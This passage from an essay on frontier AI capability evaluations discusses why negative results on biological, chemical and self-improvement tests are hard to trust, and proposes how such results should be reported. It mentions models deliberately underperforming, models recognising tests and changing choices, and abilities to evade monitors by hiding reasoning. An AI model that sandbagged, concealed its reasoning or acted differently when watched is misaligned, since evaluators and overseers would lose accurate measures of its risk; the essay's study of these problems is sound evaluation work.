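The correction changed the verdict on the third test. With 60 questions, the two scores imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. If the model had answered the refused questions as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold. On the second test, the model stayed below the threshold after the correction, but the correction covers only refusals, not wrong answers that the model might have got right with better tools or more attempts.

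OpenAI classed the model as High in biology, its level for giving meaningful help to novices with known threats. A lower bound on the model's ability is enough to support that. OpenAI also concluded that the model need not be classed as Critical, the level for helping experts create new threats, because it scored below the threshold on all four tests of that ability. A lower bound cannot establish this by itself, so the conclusion depends on how much the scores would have risen with stronger elicitation. OpenAI also concedes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose.

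For the tests most prone to refusals in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This version still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The company could not say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, so it treated the model as having done so and applied the matching safeguards. It concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, because its evaluators had observed weaknesses, including poor strategic judgment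 and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to some biology research capabilities.

Such a conclusion seems to depend on the testers. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Scientists on Anthropic's staff also found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information, so more skilled users might have got more from the same weights.

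Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again placed it below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that the company did not make clear what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden advance beforehand. According to passages he quotes, teams in one exercise had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. Fixing the tools might therefore raise the results without any change in the weights.

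Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants, including one without biological safeguards, and finds no distinct step up in biological capability. Refusals can also change quickly. An early variant with OpenAI's external filters switched off rarely refused requests to help evade DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request.

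The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra has abilities that might help it escape monitoring. It found that the model could do much harder mathematics without written reasoning than its predecessor, and could better control the content of its written reasoning. But the institute ran out of time for tests in which the model acts over many steps, and it made no claim about whether the model could evade monitors in practice. It also warned that the mathematics result might be too high if the model had already seen some of the problems.

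Google DeepMind has built a margin into its procedure. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reaches a critical capability level. Google DeepMind (2025) added broader assessments of each model's capabilities and of whether the risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 the company introduced tracked capability levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level. An early trigger allows for some missed capability, but only if the tests miss less than the gap between the tracked and critical levels.

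Listing elicitation methods does not show that they are strong enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 50% on this point. The company had promised to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but had not shown that these would match the efforts of likely attackers.

### How much suspicion is reasonable?

People who distrust negative results can cite many cases of missed capabilities. In Wang and Heckel's experiments, equal preparation raised a base model's score on a maths test from 0.6% to 40.5%, a gain far too large for a safety margin of a few points to cover. Greenblatt and Roger note that people regularly discover new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training, so a model that resists today's prompts may fail against later ones. Wrongly judging a model safe could also do more damage than wrongly judging it dangerous,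 because a developer may be unable to reverse a release.

The objection to this suspicion is that if better elicitation might always have changed the result, no failed test can ever count against the claim that a model is dangerous, and tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. For example, if evaluators count refusals as correct answers, a model that knows no biology but refuses every question would score 100%. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, warns of a similar error in its *autonomy evals guide*: evaluators who treat some failures as spurious, meaning that they have a fixable cause, may overestimate a model if some of those failures were real.

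An evaluation can test a claim about hidden capabilities if the claim specifies how much effort would be needed to reveal them. For example, researchers can test the claim that ten skilled people with fine-tuning access could raise a score from 30% to 50% in a month by giving ten such people a month. If they fail, the result counts against that claim, though a larger effort might still succeed. Nobody can refute the claim that some prompt somewhere would work, because it sets no limit on the search. The effort tested should match what likely users could manage, as in Redwood Research's comparison of a red team with lone terrorists. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the relevant effort includes years of work by strangers, and the case for suspecting hidden capabilities is much stronger.

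A low score is more convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability if the developer kept the relevant documents out of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or if fine-tuning raises the score only slowly.

Developers can also avoid the question by assuming that a model has the capability, as Anthropic did for its lower threshold. This is sensible when the precautions are easy to adopt, but restrictions on biology research also affect scientists with legitimate projects, and the assumption leaves open whether the model actually has the capability. At higher thresholds, where precautions might mean not releasing a model, developers will still want evidence that it lacks the capability.

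### What a negative result should report

"The model cannot help to design new pathogens" is a poor way to report a failed test, because it leaves out everything that might make the claim false. An invented example of a better report is this:

> The final version of the model, with its refusal training removed, scored 22% on 200 tasks. We set the threshold at 50% before testing. Six specialists spent eight weeks on prompts, tools and fine-tuning with 500 expert demonstrations, and allowed 100 attempts per task. The same methods recovered 80% of a capability planted in a similar model, so we estimate that the model could score at most about 28%. We assume that users cannot fine-tune the model or obtain its weights, and we will repeat the test in three months or when they can do either.

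The exact version matters because results go out of date quickly. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below its High level for AI self-improvement in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High in November, less than eleven weeks later. The earlier rating may well have been correct, but it applied only to the earlier model.

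Setting the threshold in advance answers Mowshowitz's complaint, because readers can then see how close the model came and what result would have changed the decision. The report should also give the score for each elicitation method. If scores were still rising when the evaluators ran out of time, the model can probably score higher than the best result reported. The estimate is more credible if the last few weeks of work didn't raise the score.

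An evaluation should report what a model knows, how often it refuses and how harmful its answers are as separate figures. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explains why. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses to use what it knows. A high refusal rate makes a model look safer than it is when its few answers are detailed enough to act on. The harmfulness score covers only the questions the model answered. Combining the three figures would hide which of them a new jailbreak or further fine-tuning could change.

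Evaluators should also report whether the model recognised the test and how much difference this made. In 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Those audits concern behaviour, not capability, but anyone applying a capability score to ordinary use needs the same information.
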